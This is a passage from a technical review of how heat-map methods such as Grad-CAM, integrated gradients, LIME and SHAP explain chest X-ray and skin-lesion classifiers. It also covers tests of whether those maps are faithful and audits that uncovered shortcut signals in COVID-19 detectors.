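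### Where Grad-CAM and the network part company

If a network does not average its last feature maps, the derivatives can differ from cell to cell, and Grad-CAM loses those differences when it averages the derivatives. Suppose a network has one 2×2 feature map, with a 2 in the top-left cell, a 4 in the bottom-right and zeros elsewhere. Its final layer gives those two cells weights of 3 and −1 and the others a weight of 0. The top-left cell therefore adds 6 to the score, and the bottom-right subtracts 4. Grad-CAM averages the four weights to get 0.5 and multiplies the whole map by it. The top-left cell gets 1 and the bottom-right gets 2, so the heat map is brightest at the cell that lowered the score.

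*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) describes this fault and proposes multiplying each cell by its own derivative before adding. In the example, this gives the correct 6 and −4. The paper shows CT scans on which a model had predicted lung abnormalities. Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and the heart, while HiResCAM, applied to the same model and scans, highlighted the lungs. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM map might have rejected a sound prediction, or reported that the model relied on a shortcut when it did not.

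DenseNets and ResNets, two common families of network, normally end with an averaging step, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map for them. HiResCAM's guarantee covers any convolutional network that ends in a single layer of weights. Neither method has a guarantee for networks that end in several such layers. A buyer would therefore need to know how a product's network ends to interpret its heat map, and the map doesn't show this.

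### Coarse grids and smooth colours

Each cell in the DenseNet-121's 10-by-10 grid corresponds to a 32-by-32-pixel square of the image. If the film covers 40 centimetres of the patient, that square is 4 centimetres wide, which is much wider than the thin line that marks the edge of a collapsed lung.

To lay the map over the film, software fills in the missing pixels by blending the values of neighbouring cells. This produces a smooth, rounded patch that looks far more detailed than the hundred numbers behind it. The blending creates the patch's outline, which does not trace the border of anything in the patient. The patch may also be slightly misplaced, because each cell's value depends on pixels well beyond the square it covers on the overlay. Selvaraju and colleagues saw their 14-by-14 maps miss bicycles in photographs and suspected that the frames were too thin for the grid.

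A finer grid can make the network or its heat maps less accurate. Zhou and colleagues removed some late layers from a network called GoogLeNet, which raised its grid from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14 cells. The network then failed to both name and locate the object correctly in 56% of photographs, down from 60%, but it misnamed the object in 35%, up from 32%. Taking the feature maps from an earlier layer also gives more cells, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that the resulting heat maps located objects less well, because earlier layers respond to simpler patterns.

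### Vision transformers

Grad-CAM suits vision transformers less well. A vision transformer is a network that cuts the image into small square patches and repeatedly exchanges information among them through a mechanism called attention. ViT-B/16, the vision transformer that Chapagai and colleagues trained, divides a film into 400 patches and represents each as a list of 768 numbers. It adds one more list, the class token, which doesn't correspond to any place on the film. This token collects information from the patches at every stage, and the network computes its scores from the token alone.

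One can still apply Grad-CAM to the transformer's 400 patches at the last stage, which form a 20 by 20 grid, finer than the DenseNet's. But the transformer's score is not an average over locations, so the map need not add up to the score. The class token has already gathered much of its information by the last stage, and the derivatives there do not trace that information back to its source patches. Information has also passed between patches, so the list for a patch in the left lung may partly describe the right lung. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, between 21% and 51% of the transformer's flags, depending on the hospital, had maps less concentrated on the chest than a uniform map would be, compared with under 3% for the DenseNet.

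In *xAI-CV*, Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025) call this family of methods unsuitable for transformers and describe two replacements. The first, attention rollout, combines the attention weights from all the layers into one map. The second, a later method, also uses derivatives to estimate how much each image patch mattered, because attention alone can mislead.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with the levelling-off problem by measuring derivatives along a whole path instead of at one point. The user picks a baseline, an image that stands for the absence of any signal and is usually black. The software brightens the baseline in small steps until it becomes the patient's film, and records each pixel's derivative at every step. A pixel's credit is its average derivative multiplied by the distance it travelled:

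$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

Here $x$ is the film, $x'$ is the baseline, $F$ is the network's score and $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the film. In the earlier example, going from $x = 0$ to $x = 2$, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Its average is 0.5 over a distance of 2, so $x$ gets a credit of $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, the whole score. The credits always add up to the difference between the film's score and the baseline's. Software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check this sum.

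The method therefore attributes the difference in output between this film and the baseline to individual pixels, so the result depends on the baseline. Black is an awkward choice for chest films because air looks dark on them. A completely black pixel has the same value as a black baseline, so it gets zero credit even if the network responded to its darkness. The air of a pneumothorax is rarely pure black, but the formula still favours bright pixels over dark ones.

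Sundararajan and colleagues argued that their straight path from baseline to film is the only one that always gives equal credit to two inputs with equal roles. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove four corrected versions, each with its own set of conditions. Such proofs matter for choosing between methods, but a map can meet every condition and still be useless to a radiologist.

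### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, needs no access to the inside of the network. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed running the model on many altered copies of an image and fitting a simple model to the results. For a film, the software divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, hides a random selection of patches in each copy, and records the score. It then looks for the weighted sum of patches that best predicts those scores:

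$$\min_{g}\ \sum_j \pi_j\,\big(f(x_j) - g(s_j)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f(x_j)$ is the network's score for copy $j$, and $s_j$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which patches were visible in that copy. The weight $\pi_j$ is larger for copies that resemble the original, $g$ is the weighted sum, and $\Omega$ limits how many patches $g$ may use. Removing a patch with a large positive weight in $g$ tends to lower the score.

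The hidden patches have to be replaced with something, and studies differ in what they use. Ribeiro and colleagues greyed them out, while Chapagai and colleagues set them to zero in the 1,000 copies they made for each explanation. A film with missing blocks is unlike the images the network was trained on, so the blocks themselves may cause part of the change in score. On a chest film, a black block might even look like air.

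The copies are a random sample, so two runs can give different weights for the same film. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking the uncertainty in LIME's explanations. The weighted sum may also fit the model's outputs badly, in which case its weights mean little. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the software can measure the fit and show it to the user, and a clinician would do well to ask for that number.

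### SHAP and Shapley values

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players are the variables, and the winnings are the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction. To find a variable's share, one reveals the variables one at a time, notes how much the expected prediction changes when that variable appears, and averages the change over every possible order:

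$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$F$ is the set of all variables, $S$ is a set of variables already revealed, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the variables in $S$ are known. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the variables in $S$ come before variable $i$.

An invented model with two variables shows the calculation.

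| Known about the patient | Expected risk of death |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| Fever | 16% |
| Low blood pressure | 20% |
| Both | 40% |

If fever comes first, it adds 6 points and low blood pressure then adds 24. If low blood pressure comes first, it adds 10 and fever then adds 20. Averaging the two orders gives fever 13 points and low blood pressure 17. Together with the starting 10, these make 40.

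Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only way to explain a prediction as a sum of shares that has three properties. The shares add up to the prediction, a missing variable gets a share of zero, and a variable's share never falls if the model changes so that the variable matters at least as much in every combination. They also show that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if its weights $\pi_j$ follow a particular formula.

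Exact calculation is rarely possible. The pneumonia dataset's 46 variables have about 70 trillion subsets, so software works from samples. It also has to decide what "unknown" means. As *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes, the SHAP software by default fills in an unknown variable with values from the whole population, ignoring what is already known about the patient. For a model that is a plain weighted sum, this gives a simple result:

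$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

SHAP values compare a patient with the average patient, so they depend on the reference population. If a linear model gives asthma a weight of −0.7 and one patient in ten has asthma, the SHAP value for asthma is −0.7 × (1 − 0.1) = −0.63 for a patient who has it and −0.7 × (0 − 0.1) = +0.07 for a patient who doesn't.

The default has odd effects when variables overlap. Suppose every asthmatic has an inhaler and nobody else does. The software would still evaluate the model on asthmatics without inhalers, even though none exist. If the model used only one of the two variables, the software would give that variable all the credit. If it accounted for the overlap, it would split the credit equally between them, since each can be inferred from the other. The default is better for repairing the model because it identifies the term that needs changing.

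For images, SHAP scores pixels or patches. Chapagai and colleagues estimated SHAP values by comparing each film with 50 randomly chosen films from other patients, so a bright area shows where the film differs from those films and may not be abnormal.

Shapley values and integrated gradients can disagree even on a simple function. Suppose a score equals the smaller of two variables, so it is high only when both are high. If the baseline is zero for both variables and a patient's values are 1 and 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first variable because it alone limits the score. Shapley values give each variable half. Sundararajan and colleagues report this example and say that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

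### Where, but not what

Each of these maps shows which places in the image mattered and how much, but not which property of each place mattered. A class activation map loses this information in one step, when it combines the 1,024 values for each cell, each measuring a different pattern, into one number. A value of 2 could come from a texture, a density or the shape of an edge. If a highlighted patch covers a chest drain and the pocket of air beside it, a radiologist cannot tell from the map which of the two raised the score.

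A heat map shows only which pixels got credit, and readers tend to infer the reason themselves. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, and found positive credit around the rims of lesions and negative credit inside them. They concluded that the network focuses on the lesion's boundary, which may be right, but is their interpretation of the map. Heat maps also can't show properties that have no location. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", which no selection of patches could explain. The overall contrast of an X-ray film, which varies between machines, would be equally invisible.

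The maps also don't show how the model combined regions. In the example with fever and low blood pressure, the two raise the risk by 6 and 10 points separately but by 30 together. SHAP splits the extra 14 points evenly, giving scores of 13 and 17. A model that just added 13 points for fever and 17 for low blood pressure would get the same scores. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs or the logic that the network applies to them. Much of radiology depends on such combinations. For example, an opacity beside a shifted windpipe can mean something different from an opacity alone.

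A heat map also cannot show that a finding was absent. If the constant $b$ for pneumothorax is −3 and every cell of the class activation map is zero, the score is 0.05, the tool reports nothing, and the heat map is blank. The map would be just as blank if the film showed a collapsed lung that the network had never learned to detect as it would be if the lungs were normal.

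## Checking whether a heat map is faithful and whether it reveals errors

Researchers have tested whether a heat map changes when the model changes, whether it highlights the disease, and whether it helps to separate right outputs from wrong ones. A clinician deciding about one patient needs a map that passes the third test, but a map can do well on the first two and still fail the third.

### Randomization tests

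*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that some heat maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces where an image changes sharply from light to dark. An edge detector contains no diagnostic model, so someone who judges heat maps by eye could mistake a tracing of the image for an explanation of the model.

The paper proposes two tests. The weight test starts with a trained network and its map of an image. The software replaces the weights in the last layer with random numbers and redraws the map, then repeats this for each earlier layer until no learned weights remain. A map that depends on the model should change along the way. For the label test, researchers shuffle the labels on the training images and train a second network to memorise them. This network matches the shuffled labels on more than 95% of its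 training images but does no better than chance on new ones, so its maps should differ from those of a network that learned the true labels.

Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation computes input gradients but discards negative values at each layer on the way back. Its map stayed almost the same however many layers the team randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that map by Grad-CAM's to add fine detail, failed in the same way.

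After the team had randomized many layers, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, but its pattern of positive and negative credit no longer matched the original. The outline survives because the method multiplies each pixel's average derivative by the pixel's difference from the baseline. For example, suppose three pixels have brightness 0, 0.1 and 0.9, and the baseline is black. Random derivatives of 0.5, −0.8 and −0.6 give credits of 0, −0.08 and −0.54. A different random set, −0.7, 0.4 and 0.5, gives 0, 0.04 and 0.45. The signs flip, but the brightest pixel gets by far the largest credit both times, so a map that shows only the size of the credit would hardly change.

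Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that these results depend on the images. Images of handwritten digits and many standard photographs show one object in the middle of the frame. An untrained network responds to the object because the image contains little else, and a trained network should respond to it too, so the two maps may match even if the method is sound. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the correct maps had to differ. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. They trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape, each to 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and both maps looked different from an untrained network's.

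Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map that does not depend on the model cannot explain it. They conclude that the weight test may be too weak to choose between methods, since guided backpropagation and plain input gradients both passed it on their tasks. Their evidence is example maps they compared by eye, the kind of judgement Adebayo and colleagues warned about. Still, the maps are enough to show that a method can fail on one set of images and pass on another.

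Passing the randomization test proves little about faithfulness, because a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent their effect. Grad-CAM passes, although in some networks its brightest cell can be one that lowered the score. If a network ends in an average, its map will almost always pass, because the map is a sum of feature maps multiplied by the finding's weights, and random weights produce a different sum. When Chapagai and colleagues randomized only the final layer of their DenseNet-121, the correlation between old and new maps on 200 films fell to 0.03. The network's maps did much worse on the harder tests.

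### Pointing to the disease

Another way to test a map is to compare it with a radiologist's outline of the finding. The best-known benchmark for this, CheXlocalize (2022), uses chest films from Stanford Hospital. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding as the reference. Three others then outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each, to set a human standard for the maps. All of them knew which findings were present.

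The benchmark uses two measures. Overlap is the area that two outlines share divided by the total area they cover together, so two equal squares that each cover half of the other score one third. The hit rate is less strict and measures how often the brightest point of the map falls anywhere inside the reference outline.

Elangovan and Ting (2026) note in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* that all seven heat-map methods in the benchmark did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 was generally the best combination, but across the ten findings its overlap averaged 24% below the radiologists' and its hit rate 29% below. The gap was widest for small, elongated or irregular findings. For lung lesions, overlap was 76% below the radiologists'. Good classification did not guarantee a good map. The network detected tubes, pacemakers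 and other devices with an AUC of 0.97, but the heat map's brightest point landed on the device only 36% of the time.

The maps did score higher than the radiologists on overlap for two findings, consolidation (fluid-filled lung) and atelectasis (collapsed lung). Radiologists often disagree about where a hazy area ends, so two outlines can overlap little even when both readers found the disease. Maps also tended to match the outlines better when the model's score was high, so they are least dependable on borderline films.

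Chapagai and colleagues repeated the pointing test on 520 findings from this benchmark. Grad-CAM hit the target for 57.5% of findings with the DenseNet and 38.1% with the vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. The hit rate varied widely by type of finding. The DenseNet's maps hit 96% of enlarged hearts at the hospital that supplied its training data, but 5% of cases of pleural thickening in Hanoi. An enlarged heart is a large target in a predictable place, whereas pleural thickening can be a thin strip along the edge of the lung.

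A miss can result from a flaw in the model or in the heat map. If a network detects pneumothorax from the chest drain, a faithful map will be brightest on the drain, which counts as a miss even though the map correctly exposes the shortcut. Another network may respond to the edge of the collapsed lung while the heat-map method highlights a different area. That also counts as a miss, and a hospital that rejected the network because of it would lose a sound model. Benchmark scores can't distinguish these cases because nobody has an independent record of what either network used. Hits are ambiguous too, since an unfaithful map could highlight the lung edge when the network relied on the drain.

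For this reason, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) used a deletion test as well as radiologists' outlines in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*. The test hides the highlighted parts of the image step by step and records the model's score. If the map is faithful, hiding its brightest parts should lower the score quickly. This tests faithfulness more directly than an outline does, but the hidden parts can themselves affect the score, as they can in LIME.

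Agreement with clinicians matters too, because an implausible map may lead them to reject a correct output. In *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) asked a radiologist to rate LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM maps on 40 films with lung cancer and 20 healthy ones, from 0 for clinically irrelevant to 3 for fully relevant. Most maps scored 0, and the radiologist noted that they often highlighted clear lung or areas outside the lungs. The ratings come from one person, in a paper that proposes a competing method, so they are weak evidence about heat maps in general.

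### Separating right outputs from wrong ones

A heat map that locates findings poorly would still be useful if it looked different when the model was wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with the DenseNet-121 and the ViT-B/16 vision transformer. They trained both models on films from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on 25,554 films from that hospital, Stanford and the two hospitals in Hanoi. They counted each pairing of a film with one of up to 12 findings as a decision, giving 303,768 decisions per model.

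The thresholds, which the team had set on NIH films, transferred badly. At Stanford, the DenseNet still ranked films with oedema (fluid in the lungs) mostly above those without it, with an AUC of 0.83. But its sensitivity for oedema fell from 42% to under 1%, or about one of the 121 films with oedema. The transformer flagged none of the 121. The DenseNet's sensitivity for an enlarged heart fell from 41% to 14%, while its sensitivity for some other findings rose. The mix of errors therefore differed between hospitals, and staff used to the model's mistakes at one would have been poorly prepared for those at another.

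To compare maps in bulk, the team needed a number for how plausible each one was. They used software to outline the chest on every film and calculated

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the map's credit that falls inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest occupies}}$$

If the chest fills 60% of a film and contains 90% of the credit, $E$ is 1.5. A map that spreads credit evenly over the film has an $E$ of 1. For the DenseNet, the median $E$ was about 1.6 for both right and wrong flags.

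They compared $E$ with the confidence margin, measured in log-odds. The table gives each measure's AUC for separating correct flags from wrong ones.

| Measure | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, confidence margin | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| DenseNet, map concentration | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Transformer, confidence margin | 0.660 | 0.656 | 0.681 |
| Transformer, map concentration | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.522 |

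The margin was a modest guide to errors at every hospital. Map concentration was nearly useless except for the DenseNet in Hanoi, and even there the margin was better.

The team also tested whether map concentration, a weak signal on its own, could improve an error detector built from the margin and from how much the score changed when they mirrored the film. They fitted the detector with and without map concentration on half of the NIH test patients, then applied it to the other half and to the new hospitals. Adding map concentration improved detection by at most 0.008 on the same scale, and the confidence intervals excluded any gain above 0.011.

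For the DenseNet in Hanoi, adding the maps lowered the detector's performance from 0.669 to 0.646. At NIH, among flags with similar margins, those with more concentrated maps had been wrong slightly more often, so the detector learned to associate concentration with error. It applied the same rule in Hanoi, where concentrated maps more often accompanied correct flags. Refitting the detector with labels from Hanoi corrected the direction of this association but brought no clear gain for flagged findings.

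Chapagai and colleagues suspect that much of this reversal comes from the mix of findings at each hospital. Maps for infiltration, a vague term for hazy lung, were among the least concentrated, with a median $E$ of 1.33 in Hanoi. The DenseNet flagged infiltration on 195 films there, but only 58 films had it, so at least 137 of those flags were wrong. That alone would link diffuse maps to errors, even if the maps for right and wrong infiltration flags looked identical. Within single findings, concentration was close to chance at telling right flags from wrong ones at both hospitals. Label errors may also have contributed, because software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, and some supposed false positives at NIH were probably real findings.

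The practical difference between the two measures is clearest when a hospital keeps only half of the flags. The counts below follow from the DenseNet's error rates in Hanoi.

| Flags kept | Total | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,160 | 656 (56.6%) | 504 |
| Half with the largest margins | 580 | about 244 (42.1%) | about 336 |
| Half with the most concentrated maps | 580 | about 292 (50.3%) | about 288 |

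Discarding the less confident half of the flags, as ranked by margin, removes about 412 false flags but also about 168 correct ones. A hospital would therefore do better to use the margin to decide which flags need closer reading than to delete that half. At NIH, sorting by map concentration was worse than keeping every flag, since 64.8% of the flags it kept were wrong, compared with 63.6% of all flags.

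The maps failed because a confident false positive comes from strong apparent evidence, which usually lies in the chest, as it does for a true positive.

The DenseNet's maps were more concentrated for diseases it had missed than for films it had correctly left unflagged, probably because many of the misses had real evidence of disease that fell just short of the threshold. The margin already captures most of this difference. In Hanoi, a correct negative lay further from the threshold than a missed finding 84% of the time. With local labels, adding the maps improved the detection of misses by 0.02 to 0.05 in three of the four tests at the new hospitals. This is the only benefit the study found for the maps, and a clinician would not get it from a screen that shows maps only for flagged findings.

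$E$ is a crude summary because it records whether the credit lies in the chest but not whether it is in the right part of the lung. A radiologist looking at a map might recognise a skin fold or a scar that this number does not capture. The team did not test any readers, so their result is stronger evidence against an automatic alarm based on concentration than against maps helping a person. *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, a 2026 study of three lung cancer models, offers some contrary evidence. Its LIME maps consistently highlighted areas outside the lung tissue for wrong predictions but concentrated inside it for correct ones. Chapagai and colleagues saw a similar but weaker relation in Hanoi and none at the other two hospitals, so a hospital would need to confirm such a pattern on its own patients before relying on it.

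### Disagreement between methods

A clinician who doubts one map might ask for another from a different method. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work, and 21 said they had seen explanations of the same prediction disagree. Most said that two methods disagree if they name different top variables, rank them differently or give them opposite signs. The paper's simplest measure of agreement is the share of top variables that two methods have in common. If each method lists five variables and three appear on both lists, the agreement is 0.6.

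On photographs, agreement depended heavily on which two methods were compared. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and a version of SHAP, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages input gradients over noisy copies of the image. These figures don't establish which method is right. LIME and that version of SHAP can agree because both hide the same patches and fit a weighted sum to the resulting scores. SmoothGrad measures how sensitive the model's output is to each pixel, while integrated gradients measures how much each pixel contributes to the output, so both could be correct even when their maps differ.

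When Krishna and colleagues showed data science researchers and engineers conflicting explanations, the participants had no reliable way to choose between them. In 86% of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do. The study did not test clinicians, who usually know less about the methods and often see only the one the vendor chose.

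Medical images show the same problem. *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (2026) includes a film of an enlarged heart for which five methods related to Grad-CAM produced substantially different maps of the same model. Across a large set of chest films, Rafferty and colleagues found little overlap between the pixels that LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM ranked as most important. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, SHAP's concentration scores were similar to Grad-CAM's but not LIME's for the DenseNet, and similar to LIME's but not Grad-CAM's for the transformer. A hospital therefore cannot assume that two methods that agreed on its old model will agree on a new one.

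The choice of heat map method can also change which model appears more trustworthy. Elangovan and Ting trained three networks to classify chest films and compared each network's heat maps before and after the final stage of training. They used only the 2,430 films that all three networks classified correctly both times. The table gives the average overlap between the earlier and later maps under two variants of Grad-CAM. An overlap of 1 means the highlighted area did not change.

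| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 looks the most stable under LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 does under Grad-CAM++. A vendor could choose whichever method made its product look best, which is why Elangovan and Ting want regulatory submissions to name the method. A stable map can also be unfaithful, because a faithful map should change if training changed what the network uses.

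Agreement between explanation methods is limited evidence for the same reason. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes how developers can train a network so that different methods agree more about it. The result may be easier to use, but a buyer could mistake agreement the developer had trained for as independent confirmation.

### Theoretical limits on attribution

Some of these problems would remain even if each method were implemented perfectly. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied what a user can infer from an attribution about how the model would behave if the input changed. For example, a radiologist might want to know whether the score would fall if a marker were not on the film.

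Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its credits add up to the difference between the model's output for this patient and its average output for the baseline. It is linear, in the paper's sense, if it treats each variable separately whenever the model does, as an additive model without pair terms does.

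An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose three models each compute a score only from the brightness of a marker, which is 1 on this film and 0 in the baseline. They could behave as follows.

| Model | Score at brightness 0 | At 0.5 | At 0.9 | At 1 | Credit for the marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

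Dimming the marker slightly leaves model A's score unchanged, lowers B's and raises C's. The marker still gets the same credit in all three, because completeness makes the credit equal to the difference between the scores at the two ends of the range, whatever the scores in between. A fourth model's score could start at 0, rise and return to 0, so the marker would get no credit even though the score was sensitive to it.

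The theorem generalises this. Suppose a user looks at the credit and decides whether the model is sensitive to a feature near this patient's value. Sensitivity is the chance of correctly answering yes, and specificity is the chance of correctly answering no, each for the least favourable model. For any model class as flexible as an ordinary neural network, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule based on the credit alone can guarantee

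$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} > 1$$

A coin toss already gives a sum of 1. The plain derivative does better for very small changes, because those are what it measures, but it isn't guaranteed to do better for larger ones.

This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable for trained networks than for the models in the proof. The team therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared the attributions with the actual effects of changing the inputs. SHAP and integrated gradients were near chance in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The image tests used small pictures of digits, clothing and everyday objects, changed one pixel at a time, and did not include Grad-CAM. They are therefore only indirect evidence about heat maps of chest films,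 where the question is usually about a whole region.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely, then testing it directly by changing the feature and running the model again. If the model's output cannot change too abruptly, repeated runs can answer the question as reliably as the user wants. For a ten-pixel watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence of a given size more than 90% of the time without false alarms. A less formal test needs far fewer runs. Researchers studying hand radiographs used one to confirm that their network relied on the blur. But they had added the blur themselves, and a developer who does not yet suspect a particular signal would not know what to add or remove.

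## Finding and removing a wrong signal the model has learned

Developers who do not yet suspect a particular signal can look for one by auditing the model over many films. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, did this for networks that detect COVID-19 on chest radiographs. Their audit had four steps:

1. They tested the networks on films from hospitals that had supplied no training data. A large drop in accuracy suggests that a network relies on something peculiar to its training hospitals, but does not show what it is.
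2. They drew heat maps for many films and looked for bright areas with no medical meaning. This gave them suspects.
3. They trained other networks to alter films so that a COVID-negative film would pass for a positive one, and the reverse. An altered film shows what changed as well as where.
4. They edited real films, changed one suspected signal at a time and measured how far the score moved. This tests whether the signal affects the output, which the maps only suggest.

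### Shortcuts in the COVID-19 models

By 2020 several groups had reported very accurate COVID-19 detectors. Many had taken all their positive X-rays from one set of sources and all their negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this arrangement with 408 positive X-rays from an online repository, compiled from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 negative X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center. They also built a dataset from hospitals around Valencia, Spain, where they expected fewer differences between sources, although the positive and negative X-rays again came from separate collections.

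*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024), a dissertation that includes a later version of the study, reports that the network trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new films from the same sources and 0.76 on the Valencian films. The network trained on the Valencian films had an AUC of 0.995 on new films from its own sources and 0.70 on the first dataset. Since an AUC of 0.5 is chance, the first network lost about half of its advantage over guessing and the second lost about 60%.

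The drop may have occurred because the two datasets posed different tasks, since films in scientific papers probably show more obvious disease than films from patients who merely tested positive. The team therefore repeated the comparison, counting a Valencian film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the gap remained. It also appeared in nine other architectures, including three designed for detecting COVID-19.

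The team made the heat maps with a variant of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, here COVID-negative films, instead of using one black image. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the laterality markers, the letters that show the patient's left or right side, which differed in style between the collections. Other bright areas included arrows printed on films from scientific papers, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not routinely use any of these features outside the lungs to assess COVID-19. Several earlier studies of similar models had published one to three heat maps each and reported no shortcut. DeGrave recommends examining maps across a whole sample, though this takes a lot of work.

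The altered films came from a pair of networks. One turned negative films into positive ones and the other did the reverse, and they were trained so that a film sent through both would come back nearly unchanged. The networks made the lungs more or less opaque, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also added and removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. They learned these changes from the two collections, not from the COVID-19 detectors, so the detectors might have ignored some of them. When the team ran the detectors on the altered films, the detectors reliably switched their answers. This shows that the changes together affected the answers, but not which changes were responsible.

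The team edited films to test the effects of the markers and the shoulder position separately. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative film. On another negative film, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear on positive films. The table shows scores converted from the log-odds that DeGrave reports.

| Edit | Log-odds before and after | Score before and after |
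|---|---|---|
| Negative film gets the positive film's marker | −13.86 → −0.01 | 1 in a million → 50% |
| Positive film gets the negative film's marker | 10.00 → 4.37 | 99.995% → 98.8% |
| Negative film's shoulders moved up | −11.24 → −4.77 | 1 in 76,000 → 0.8% |

Any edit disturbs a film, so the team also swapped or moved 1,000 random patches of the same size for comparison. None lowered the positive film's output as much as editing the marker did, and only about four in 1,000 raised the negative film's output as much. Repeating the edits on a random sample of films gave similar results. The positive film still scored 98.8% without its own marker, so the marker was not the only signal.

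The audit also showed that external validation can miss a shortcut. In both datasets, men made up a larger share of the positive patients than of the negative ones, and the same architecture could learn to identify a patient's sex from a film with an AUC of about 0.95 or higher, even at the other hospitals. A detector that used sex would therefore keep part of its accuracy there. Patient positioning also differed between positive and negative patients in the same way in both datasets. The team concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of COVID-19, so even the 0.76 probably overstated their ability to detect the disease.

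### Skin-lesion classifiers, read by dermatologists

Laterality markers are easy to recognise once a map highlights them. A wrong signal is harder to identify in a photograph of skin, because a lesion's colour, texture and pigment all occupy the same place. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five classifiers, two of them smartphone apps, that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it.

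For each classifier, the team trained generators to produce two versions of a photograph, one that the classifier would classify as benign and one as malignant. They modified an existing method so that the generator changed only attributes that moved the classifier's output in the intended direction. Two dermatologists then compared thousands of these images, without knowing which classifier each pair was made for, and described every difference they saw in their own words. Counting the differences showed which attributes each classifier tended to use.

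Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and dermatologists treat it as a warning sign too. But the classifiers also responded to the skin around the lesion, including its hair, texture and colour. For one classifier, the dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness in 42% of the pairs from one dataset.

The team could test pinkness directly, on 20,260 images, because software can shift the colour of a photograph without changing anything else. Pinker images were rated more benign by one classifier and more malignant by one of the apps, which agreed with the generated pairs. A change of lighting or camera could therefore change the classification. The effects of the other attributes are less certain, because no available tool could add an irregular pigment network, for example, without altering the rest of the lesion.

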